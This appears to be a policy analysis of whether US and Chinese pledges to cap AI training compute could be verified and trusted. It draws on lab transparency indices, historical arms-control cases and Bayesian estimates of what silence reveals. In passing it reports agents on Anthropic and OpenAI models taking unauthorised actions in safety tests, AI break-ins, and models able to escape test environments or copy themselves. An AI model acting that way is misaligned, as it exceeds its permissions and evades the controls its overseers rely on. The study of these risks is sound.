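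Nine of the 100 questions concern compute, including the number of operations in the final run, the type and number of chips, and the energy used. A rival would want these facts, and companies in both countries are especially reluctant to disclose them. According to Stanford Report (2025), ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water. These ten include every scored company in the table except Meta. Google, OpenAI and xAI earned no points on the basic facts about a model, such as its size and architecture, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba earned some.

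The gap is much wider on the Safety Index, where the American labs average 1.78 and the Chinese labs 0.74. The reviewers found no published safety framework or clear whistleblower policy at any of the three Chinese labs. But the low grades partly reflect missing information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a lab with poor practices from one that doesn't describe them, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its survey. The institute also has to take official reports as truthful. A lab that wrote excellent reports about its products and hid one training run could therefore do well on both indices.

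### What Chinese labs publish about safety

Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, a September Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026). Thorbecke attributed the count to Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. It probably comes from Concordia's 2026 *State of AI Safety in China* report, which Concordia announced on 14 July in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

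The count favors the labs, because a lab needed only one set of results in a year to be included. A developer that tested one model and released nine others without results would still be among the five.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, also evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* noted that CAICT's tests had found high risks in Chinese models, but that most of the published results were anonymous. A ministry official could presumably find out from CAICT which model got which result, but a reader in Washington cannot. The same could happen with a training cap if Chinese inspectors reported violations to their ministry and published only totals.

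### Who could expose a lab

In the United States, reporters and courts have made labs reveal things they had kept quiet. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* that the Chinese government has dismantled the organisations that could do this. Since Xi came to power in 2012, it has crushed independent campaign groups, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. An employee worried about a lab would find few investigative journalists or public-interest lawyers to turn to.

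The authorities can easily silence individual critics. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that big-data surveillance and a planned national digital identity system would give the state more control over citizens. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account. Censors have also removed articles that asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world. Wang notes that people can still complain about job losses and scams, especially if they frame their complaints as a matter of responsible governance.

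Some Chinese journalists and employees have exposed technology companies anyway. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of the algorithms that set delivery riders' deadlines and described riders who ran red lights to meet them. The two main delivery companies, Meituan and Ele.me, announced changes within days.

A case at Huawei suggests that an insider may talk about training inside a Chinese lab, particularly when a published model has already raised suspicion. In July 2025 an anonymous group analysed the parameters of an open-weight model in Huawei's Pangu series and claimed that it derived from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied this. Someone who claimed to work on Pangu then posted an account on GitHub, an American code-sharing site, accusing colleagues of passing off other companies' models as their own. Nobody has publicly confirmed that person's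 identity.

These cases embarrassed companies, not the national leadership. A lab that broke a cap against Beijing's wishes might be exposed in a similar way, and officials might even welcome the story. But if Beijing had ordered the violation, censors would delete the story and the police would look for the source.

The earlier hypothetical comparison gave both kinds of Chinese breach a 30 per cent chance of discovery, which now looks too simple. But doubling that chance to 60 per cent for breaches by disobedient labs would lower the chance of a hidden Chinese breach only from 16.8 to 15.6 per cent, because almost all of the danger in that example comes from breaches that the government chose.

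A model AI law drafted by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require whistleblower systems and penalise retaliation with at least twelve months' wages, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026). It would cover a broader range of concerns than the European Union's AI Act. The draft has no legal force, though an earlier scholars' draft did influence China's privacy law of 2021. Even if it passed, it would protect employees mainly from their employer, so it would do little to protect someone who had revealed a state project.

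Chinese officials have discussed making it an offence under the 2015 National Security Law to steal or leak a Chinese company's proprietary AI technology, according to a July Reuters report cited in RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). An engineer who gave a foreign reporter proof of a forbidden run would probably have to include some of that technology. Fear of prosecution could make a leak unlikely even if hundreds of people knew about the run.

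### Whether labs would keep publishing their models

A restraint agreement could change Chinese labs' reasons for publishing their models' parameters. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at around $200 million, and the lab then lets others use the model without paying it. In return, the lab gets attention, which helps it attract investors and staff. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that labs short of chips struggle to serve customers while they train their next models. Letting people run a model on their own machines solves part of that problem.

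Much of this strategy suits a company that is trying to catch up. If a cap held American labs back until Chinese labs caught up, the Chinese labs would have better products to sell and less reason to give them away. That might take years under a cap of 10^26 operations, since released Chinese models are still well below it.

Safety is a more immediate reason to stop releasing open weights, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Bessent's stated aim in May was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. An agreement that served that aim would limit open-weight releases, so by asking for one, Washington would lose its best way to examine Chinese models.

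Beijing's October draft on export controls is a first sign of whether American testers could get access to Chinese models. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are both above its threshold for model size, as The Straits Times noted. The draft promises simpler export procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences. However, Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that it would prohibit exports of AI that is very good at writing malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying itself, unless the technology is already public. American testers would particularly want to examine models with these abilities.

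If the draft's threshold for training compute were also the agreed cap, a lab that had exceeded it might need a licence to publish the model abroad. Beijing could refuse the licence to stop a dangerous model from spreading, or to hide the breach. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry has said access through websites and apps would remain outside the restrictions. Foreigners could therefore still test what models offered that way can do, though they couldn't count the parameters without downloading them.

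For now, Beijing seems to want open models to continue. The day after Kimi K3 appeared, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) pointed out that he also called for technological monitoring and early warning systems in the same speech. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that the government may sort open models into tiers by risk.

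Even if Chinese labs keep publishing their models, that will do little to expose deliberate cheating. A lab that published nine of its ten models would hide the one that broke the cap.

### Whether American labs are any more open

American labs are also secretive about their unreleased models, and they publish the parameters of far fewer models than Chinese labs do. Most people heard of the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack only because of the attack. A contributor to the ChinaFile discussion wrote that Anthropic's Mythos remained largely obscure even to the most engaged analysts, and expected more models like it. An American engineer can download and examine Kimi K3, but a Chinese engineer can't do that with the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

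This is a good objection to the idea that Chinese labs are simply more secretive. They volunteer at least as much as their American competitors about the facts that matter most for a cap, such as model size and training compute. But transparency, as used here, also depends on whether information gets out when a lab or its government wants to keep it secret, and the two countries differ more in that respect.

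Outsiders also learn about American models from foreign evaluators. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled tests. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), an article by a Tsinghua University scholar, discussed the findings nine days later. A foreign institute could run similar tests on a Chinese open-weight model, but it would need the lab's cooperation to test an unreleased one.

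The break-ins of 2026 described earlier all involved American models. Chinese agents may have caused fewer accidents, perhaps because their developers had less compute to run them. Similar accidents may also have happened in China, and the labs or the authorities kept them quiet. Judging the two countries by their reported incidents would penalise the one that reports more.

If nobody leaks, Washington should therefore be less reassured about China than Beijing is about America. In the earlier example of a run known to 200 people, three months without a leak lowered Beijing's estimate of the chance of cheating from 20 to about 3 per cent. If Chinese employees are ten times less likely to talk than American ones, the same three months should lower Washington's estimate only to about 18 per cent. The difference nearly disappears if the American run is a classified project whose staff are as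 afraid to talk as Chinese staff.

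## How open and closed states have kept earlier agreements

Political scientists have long argued about whether open states keep their promises better than closed ones. Most of the evidence comes from military alliances and threats of force. Five past agreements are more like a restraint pledge, because in each a government promised to give something up.

### What research says about democracies' promises

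Lipson argues in *Reliable Partners* that constitutional democracies have a "contracting advantage", meaning they can settle conflicts with one another through lasting agreements. Because outsiders can follow their politics closely, he says, democracies find it hard to bluff, deceive or plan a surprise attack. They also find it easier to make long-term commitments, which Lipson attributes to constitutions, open politics and voters. He thinks democracies also have an advantage when leaders change.

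The argument is about two democracies dealing with each other, so only half of it could apply to the United States and China. Beijing might trust an American pledge more because it can read American newspapers, but Washington would have no such reassurance about a Chinese pledge.

Alliances between democracies tend to last longer, which seems to support Lipson. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Gartzke and Gleditsch 2004) argues that this evidence is misleading. States sign formal alliances to make their promises more believable, so a state that others already trust has less need to sign one. Democracies' alliances may therefore last longer because their informal promises are weak. The paper describes democracies as "most improved" by formal commitments.

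Gartzke and Gleditsch measured reliability by whether allies intervened, instead of how many alliances states signed or how long these lasted. Their results suggest that democracies make less reliable allies, and they propose two possible reasons. Following policy takes ordinary citizens time and effort, which gives organised interest groups an advantage. Governments also change regularly, and a new one may want to benefit different people.

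Both reasons apply to an American promise on AI. Frontier labs are an organised interest that would lose a lot from a cap, and the White House changes hands every four or eight years. Gartzke and Gleditsch would have the least trust in an informal commitment such as an understanding between two presidents, with no statute or treaty behind it.

A third view is that the type of government hardly matters. In *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, Nieman and Gibler (2023) point out that democracies cluster in peaceful regions, especially Western Europe, where allies seldom have to fight for one another. After accounting for this, they find that democracies and other states are equally reliable, and that states in dangerous regions break their commitments more often. For example, democratic France abandoned democratic Czechoslovakia in 1938, when keeping its promise could have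 meant war with Germany. Similarly, Chinese labs' compliance with a training cap would be weak evidence of their reliability if they lacked the chips to exceed it.

### What research says about threats

The usual argument is that democracies make more believable threats because voters punish a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. A leader who risks it is probably not bluffing. Potter and Baum studied 35 years of military disputes and found that audience costs make threats more believable only in democracies with both widespread, effective media and a strong opposition. Otherwise voters may never learn that their leader backed down.

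Jessica Weeks, an American political scientist, argued in 2008 that many autocrats face audience costs too. The audience can be a politburo or a group of generals, if its members can act together against the leader and outsiders can see that they might. Nikita Khrushchev did not personally control the KGB, the Soviet secret police, and his colleagues secured its support before removing him as leader in 1964. A ruler who controls the police and hands out all the top jobs has much less to fear, because plotters risk prison and his allies would lose their positions if he fell.

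Weeks tested this on military disputes from 1946 to 1999. She asked how often the target of a threat or an attack responded with military action of its own, on the assumption that targets are less likely to resist a threat they believe. After allowing for factors such as military power, distance and alliances, she estimated these chances of a military response:

| Government making the threat | Chance of a military response |
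|---|---|
| Established democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party state | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime (one ruler controls the police and appointments) | 48% |

Single-party states did as well as democracies, which would support the credibility of a Chinese government with strong collective leadership. But China under Xi has moved away from collective leadership. It abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and in October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including one of the two vice-chairmen of the body that commands the armed forces. China may now be closer to the personalist type than it was in the years Weeks studied.

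Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, examined the data sets that researchers had most often used to show a democratic advantage. These contained few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. The data sets also did not properly measure whether threats worked. For example, if a target refused a demand but took no military action, a study that counts only military responses would record the threat as a success. In a new data set limited to threats meant to force a concession, democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states. This weakens the usual evidence for a democratic advantage and makes Weeks's percentages less informative about whether threats work.

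None of this research tests a promise to limit AI. Everyone notices when an ally fails to send troops, but a lab may exceed a cap without outsiders being able to tell. Audience costs also arise only if voters or party elders learn of a breach and disapprove of it, and some would forgive a leader who cheated a rival to gain an advantage. Still, the research gives little reason to assume that the United States would keep a pledge better than China just because it is a democracy.

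### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975. By then the Soviet government had already set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of institutes and factories that became the core of the largest biological weapons programme known. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. This was voluntary defection, because Soviet leaders ordered the work. The state's control over its scientists helped to keep it secret.

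An accident almost exposed the programme early. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The outbreak was a strong clue, and the United States publicly raised its suspicions in March 1980, but it could not prove what had happened. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible for years.

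Proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. He described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), confirmed the account after defecting to the United States in 1992.

The British and American governments privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev about the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1990, and their experts visited several Soviet sites in January 1991. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and banned further work. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September to visit one another's facilities, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s without foreigners ever getting into Russia's main military biological sites.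 The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Inspections can reveal secrets that have nothing to do with a breach, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman centre their model of arms control on this problem.

The long secrecy says something about how likely people in a closed state are to talk. Suppose that only 1,000 of Biopreparat's employees understood its purpose, and that Pasechnik was the first of them to give a foreign government decisive evidence. One such disclosure in 58 quarters implies that each of them had roughly this chance of talking in any three months:

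1 ÷ (1,000 × 58) ≈ 0.002 per cent

This estimate is crude because it rests on a single event and the figure of 1,000 is a guess. But the estimate is hundreds of times lower than the 1 per cent assumed earlier for an American lab. If 200 people, each with this chance of talking, knew about a forbidden training run, the chance of a leak within three months would be about 0.3 per cent, so Washington could learn almost nothing from the absence of a leak.

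Chinese AI engineers are much less isolated than Soviet weapons scientists were. They publish papers and have friends and former classmates abroad, so the Soviet figure is probably too low for them. The figure for a military project in China could be closer to the Soviet one.

American openness didn't reassure Moscow either. President Nixon publicly gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the US Army then destroyed its stocks. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed it and had assumed the Americans were hiding their programme. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991.

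### The toxins the CIA kept

Soviet suspicions had some basis, because the CIA kept poisons it should have destroyed. In February 1970 Nixon extended his decision on biological weapons to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The CIA had a small stock at Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland. Nathan Gordon, a CIA chemist, had it moved to an agency laboratory in Washington. The stock included about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people.

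Richard Helms, the CIA director at the time, testified that he had given instructions to get rid of the toxins. Gordon testified that nobody had told him to destroy them, and investigators found no written order from Helms. On this evidence, the breach was an involuntary defection, since officials several levels below the president did not carry out his decision.

The public found out about the toxins because of an unrelated scandal. In December 1974, the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The next month, the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate. In the spring of 1975, while the CIA was reviewing its past for questionable activities, employees found the toxins, and the agency informed the committee. William Colby, by then the agency's director, testified about them in public on 16 September 1975.

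A free press and an independent legislature exposed the breach more than five and a half years after Nixon's order on toxins, but neither was looking for it. If Hersh had written about something else, the toxins might have stayed in the laboratory for much longer.

Soon after the breach became public, the government corrected it by destroying the remaining toxins or giving them to scientists for research. The breach was mainly of Nixon's own policy, because the Biological Weapons Convention gave members nine months to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful uses, and it had been in force for less than six months when Colby testified. In 1976 the Senate created a permanent committee to oversee the intelligence agencies.

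The earlier discussion of American labs was mostly about whether a president has the legal authority to stop them. Nixon had all the authority he needed over the CIA but no way of knowing whether it had obeyed him. A president who promised Beijing to stay under a training cap would need to check on the defence and intelligence agencies as well as the companies.

### A banned gas from eastern China

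CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out CFC-11 and similar gases. China stopped authorised production of CFC-11 in 2007, ahead of the 2010 deadline for developing countries.

Scientists can detect illegal production from thousands of miles away, because CFC-11 survives in the air for about 50 years and spreads around the world. They measure its concentration at remote stations and work out emissions with simple bookkeeping:

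emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed naturally

Without emissions, the amount of CFC-11 in the air would fall by roughly 2 per cent a year. It had been falling more slowly because old foam still leaks the gas, and after 2012 the decline slowed by about half. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. They considered whether demolished buildings might be releasing more gas from old foam, but thought new, unreported production was more likely, probably in East Asia.

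In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11. In May 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol traced 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, chiefly Shandong and Hebei provinces, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Those measurements were not enough to locate the source of the rest.

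Chinese officials questioned whether the illegal production they had found could explain such a large rise, but they inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal workshops and tightened monitoring of the raw materials. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to about their level before the increase, and global emissions had fallen by roughly a quarter. Two papers in *Nature* reported the declines in February 2021.

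The central government most likely did not intend the breach. Small factories made money from a cheap banned product, and there is no good evidence that Beijing wanted them to. For several years Beijing either did not know or did not look hard enough. Chinese enforcement worked within about a year of foreign scientists publishing the evidence. Of the five cases, this one is the most encouraging about China's ability to enforce a pledge that Beijing wants to keep.

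Unlike CFC-11 emissions, a training run leaves no chemical trace for foreign scientists to measure. The CFC-11 ban was also easy for China to enforce, because foam makers could use other chemicals and no Chinese leader thought that national power depended on CFC-11. The Chinese government would have a stronger motive to overlook a breach by an AI lab.

### The promise not to steal trade secrets

The closest precedent for a restraint pledge between the United States and China is a promise Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015. They said that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying for national security. The agreement was not a treaty and created no inspections, but senior officials from both countries would meet twice a year to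 discuss cybercrime.

The American security firm FireEye recorded a fall in intrusions by 72 groups that it believed to be based in China or working for Chinese state interests. It counted about 60 successful break-ins in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. Other evidence makes the agreement look less successful than this count alone would.

But FireEye's figures for break-ins had started to drop in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye offered several other explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which could have stopped military hackers from working for companies on the side. The United States had also been increasing its pressure on China. The Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Washington was threatening sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. The remaining hackers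 may also have become better at hiding, which would make the drop look larger than it was.

These explanations can each be partly right. American pressure may have produced the agreement, which might then have prolonged a decline that was already under way. The agreement's effect is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what Chinese hackers would have done without it.

Accusations of cheating came almost at once. In October 2015, another American security firm, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies since the agreement, starting the day after it. The US government accused Beijing of breaking its word only in November 2018, through Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency. That December, the Justice Department charged two men who it said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from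 more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said this violated the 2015 commitment.

China denied the charges. The two men never faced trial in the United States, and American officials have continued to accuse China of stealing commercial secrets. If the charges are true, a ministry took part in the theft, which points to voluntary defection. But a provincial office of the ministry might have acted without the leadership's approval, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

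The wording of the promise made a breach difficult to prove. The same break-in at an aircraft manufacturer would be permitted if China wanted to learn about military technology but forbidden if it wanted to help a Chinese competitor. An investigator can trace the stolen files but has to guess the purpose. A training cap would be clearer in this respect, because the number of operations does not depend on intent. But each theft had a victim with a reason to hire investigators, and an over-cap training run would have no such victim.

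### The American exit from the Iran nuclear deal

In the final case, an open state publicly withdrew from an agreement. The United States and five other powers reached a nuclear deal with Iran on 14 July 2015. Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material. In return, the other parties would lift sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored Iran's compliance and repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within the limits.

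On 8 May 2018, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear deal. He argued that it was too generous because some of its limits would expire and it did not cover Iran's missiles. American sanctions returned in two stages, in August and November. The United States was very open about its decision, which Iran learned of at the same time as everyone else, but this transparency did not protect Iran.

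Obama never submitted the Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty. In March 2015, four months before the parties finished negotiating, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Because the US political system is open, Iran could see this risk before it accepted the deal.

Calling this an open exit is slightly generous to the United States, because the Iran nuclear deal had no withdrawal clause and the United States did not use its procedure for settling disputes. Iran called the American move a violation, and the European parties regretted it and tried to preserve the deal. Still, the United States hid nothing, which sets this case apart from the other four.

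Iran kept to the limits for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on its stockpile and on enrichment, again in public, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The inspectors did their job well throughout and reported each step, but the agreement had collapsed because one side no longer wanted it.

Closed states also leave agreements openly. *AI Dialogue with China*, an R Street Institute commentary against binding AI limits, cites Japan, which gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw from the naval treaties. But American elections make a reversal more likely in one respect, since they regularly bring to power someone who campaigned against what the last president signed.

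### What the five cases show together

| Case | Kind of failure | How it became known | Time until then | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Voluntary defection | Defector | over 14 years | Admission by a new government; disputed compliance since |
| CIA toxins | Involuntary defection | Agency's own search during a Senate inquiry | over 5 years | Disposal and closer oversight |
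| CFC-11 from eastern China | Probably involuntary defection | Air measurements | about 5 years | Crackdown; emissions fell |
| Commercial hacking | Probably voluntary defection, if US charges are true | Security firms; US officials | weeks for first claims; 3 years for a US accusation | Denial and further accusations |
| Iran nuclear deal | Open exit | Public announcement | same day | Iran dropped its own limits a year later |

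The table does not show that open states consistently expose their breaches sooner. The CIA's toxins stayed hidden for about as long as the illegal Chinese production of CFC-11. The CIA worked in secret, while the Chinese factories released a gas that foreign scientists could measure. In these two cases, the type of activity affected how long the breach stayed hidden at least as much as the type of state did. This supports the earlier suspicion that a classified American AI project could stay hidden much longer than a commercial one.

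When a government wanted to comply, exposure led it to fix the violation. The US government got rid of the toxins, and the Chinese government cracked down on the foam makers. In both cases, outsiders or investigators told leaders something they hadn't known or hadn't acted on, and the leaders could then fix the problem with their existing powers. Soviet leaders already knew about their programme. Exposure put them under pressure, but Russia admitted the breach only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. When the United States charged Chinese hackers, the Chinese government denied the accusations.

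These responses fit the earlier point that a rival can judge whether a breach was involuntary partly by what the government does next. But a government could punish a few scapegoats and continue the breach in secret.

These conclusions rest on five cases, chosen because something went wrong in each and because together they cover voluntary defection, involuntary defection and open exit. The cases show that each kind of failure happens, but estimating how often would also require counting the agreements that states kept. The Soviet Union, a closed state, kept one such agreement when it destroyed 1,846 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, with American inspectors watching. It was breaking its agreement on biological weapons at the same time.

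The known cases are also a biased sample. Suppose an open state and a closed state each broke ten agreements, and historians found out about nine of the open state's breaches but only three of the closed state's. They might conclude that the open state cheated three times as often.

The earlier cases also differ from AI in the countries and stakes involved. Xi's China is much richer and more connected to the world than the Soviet Union was, and neither shellfish toxin nor insulating foam seemed likely to give anyone a decisive lead over a rival. A fairer test would start from all agreements to limit weapons or technology, regardless of how they ended. Even that test would miss breaches that nobody has discovered.

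## How much each side should trust the other's pledge

A government keeps a restraint pledge only if it goes on wanting to and its labs then obey. If *w* is the chance that the government stays willing for as long as the pledge lasts, and *E* is its enforceability, then:

chance of keeping the pledge = *w* × *E*

Suppose Beijing sees an 80 per cent chance that Washington will stay willing and a 60 per cent chance that American labs will then obey. Washington thinks Beijing is less likely to stay willing, at 60 per cent, but more likely to control its labs, at 80 per cent. Both products come to 48 per cent. (The probabilities in all these examples are illustrations, not estimates of the real countries.)

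The two pledges are equally doubtful but need different remedies. Even a completely sincere American government would keep its pledge only 60 per cent of the time, because American labs would disobey it the other 40 per cent. Beijing should therefore care most about whether Congress gives the president power over labs. China's pledge would also have only a 60 per cent chance of being kept even if Beijing had perfect control over Chinese labs, so Washington should care most about Beijing's reasons for keeping its word.

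A government also has to stay willing to keep its pledge. If it has a 90 per cent chance of staying willing each year, its chance of staying willing for five years is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. A one-year pause therefore deserves more trust than a permanent cap. Outsiders can find it hard to tell fading willingness from weak enforcement, because a government that is losing interest in a pledge may stop checking its labs long before it announces anything.

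### What silence is worth

Most of the time, neither side would have any news of a breach. Let *p* be the suspicion of cheating that a government starts with and *T* the other side's transparency. If there are no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the suspicion that should remain after a period without news:

remaining suspicion = *p*(1 − *T*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *T*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose each government starts by thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is breaking its pledge. If cheating would be discovered 80 per cent of the time, finding none should lower that estimate to 0.06 ÷ 0.76, or about 8 per cent. If cheating would be discovered only 20 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to 0.24 ÷ 0.94, or about 26 per cent.

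Waiting longer could in theory make up for the difference. If each quarter brought an independent 20 per cent chance of discovery, seven quarters without a discovery would also lower the suspicion to about 8 per cent. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a project that was well hidden in its first year will probably be well hidden in its second. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, went undiscovered for more than 50 quarters.

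Silence would be even less informative if Beijing hid bad news on purpose. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the research firm Trivium, discussed this possibility in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold information after a major AI accident.

Talks might give outsiders a little more information. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials valued talks for the insight they offer into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing may be less keen on talks for the same reason.

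### The American sceptics

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and then uses state power to keep its partners from enforcing the obligations. They expect the Communist Party to make sure that Chinese labs ignore any limit, and they put the chance that a treaty would restrain advanced AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero". If they are right, Beijing's control over its labs is no reason to trust its pledge.

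Some recent events fit this view. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Less than four months earlier, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, in The Straits Times, reports that in September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. Even if all of this is true, it shows hostility and a desire for American technology rather than a broken promise to limit AI. It should lower Washington's estimate of *w*, but not to zero.

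Dodge and Hochberg also think China wants arms control because it is behind and a slowdown would help it catch up. That gives Beijing a good reason to sign, and perhaps to comply at first, since the United States would resume racing if it caught China cheating. But Washington should expect Beijing to become less willing to comply as Chinese labs catch up.

Dodge and Hochberg consider verification nearly impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and then plan a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. This is a strong objection to rules about how people use AI, but a weaker one to a cap on training, which applies whatever the model does afterwards. They want Washington to deny China chips and cloud access instead. That also requires tracking chips, but a government can monitor its own exports much more easily than a rival's data centres.

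Their fear that an agreement would restrain only the United States depends on American labs obeying it. This reverses the usual contrast, in which Washington is the side with weak enforcement. Their own evidence on export controls is mixed:

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.
- Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities that had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services.
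- Customers in China could still reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI had nominally banned the region.

Smugglers and foreign resellers are harder to police than a few well-known labs in California, so these leaks are only weak evidence of how well the US would enforce a training cap. It is still much safer to assume strong enforcement of a cap that Congress has written into law than of a president's promise.

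Weak American enforcement would make the bargain less lopsided but would not balance it. Sceptics might put American willingness and enforceability at 95 per cent each, and Chinese willingness at 5 per cent and enforceability at 80 per cent. Multiplying each pair gives a 90 per cent chance that the United States keeps its pledge and a 4 per cent chance that China does. If American enforceability were only 60 per cent, the American figure would fall to 57 per cent, still far above China's. The sceptics' conclusion therefore depends mainly on their view of Chinese willingness.

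The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advises the US government to talk to China but sign no agreements. It worries that a party could openly withdraw from a treaty or secretly break it, and argues that AI has no equivalent of the tonnage limits in the naval treaties of the 1920s. A model's parameter count is a poor measure of its capability, and research that complies with a treaty looks the same as research that doesn't.

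The number of operations in a training run is a better measure than the number of parameters, though outsiders can't observe it directly. Limits on warship tonnage had problems too, since Japan built heavy cruisers well above the agreed 10,000 tons while still party to the naval treaty. R Street makes a stronger point when it says that a limit nobody can check favours the side more willing to cheat.

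R Street accepts crisis channels, voluntary norms and efforts to reach consensus on military AI, because none of these would hold American labs back if China failed to reciprocate. This position is prudent if unrestrained development is fairly safe. If it is not, signing nothing also carries a large risk, and R Street does not weigh that risk against the risk that China would cheat.

### Why Beijing would doubt an American promise

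Chinese doubts about Washington mostly concern whether it means what it says and whether its rules bind American companies. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, often signals official thinking. In late August it published a long attack on Anthropic, *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease", 2026). One complaint was that the White House had weakened its executive order on advanced AI. An early version gave the government access to new models for 90 days before release, but the final one cut this to 30 days and stressed that participation was voluntary.

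The account also set conditions for substantive talks, according to Perfil's *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU*, which carried a Bloomberg report. Washington would have to show that its own companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, and the two sides would have to agree on what separates a real security threat from technological competition.

**Changes of administration.** *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025), an American account, supports this worry by describing how much one election changed. The Biden administration believed a country could lead the AI race while managing the risks. The Trump administration sees AI as a race to win, and it narrowed the government's AI safety work to cybersecurity and alignment (making models do what their creators intend).

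Wu Xinbo, dean of international studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, was more reassuring after the midterms, telling the Global Times that the Republican losses had not altered Trump's basic approach to China. But his assessment doesn't cover the president who takes office in January 2029. Trump himself tied good relations to both leaders staying in power when he told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

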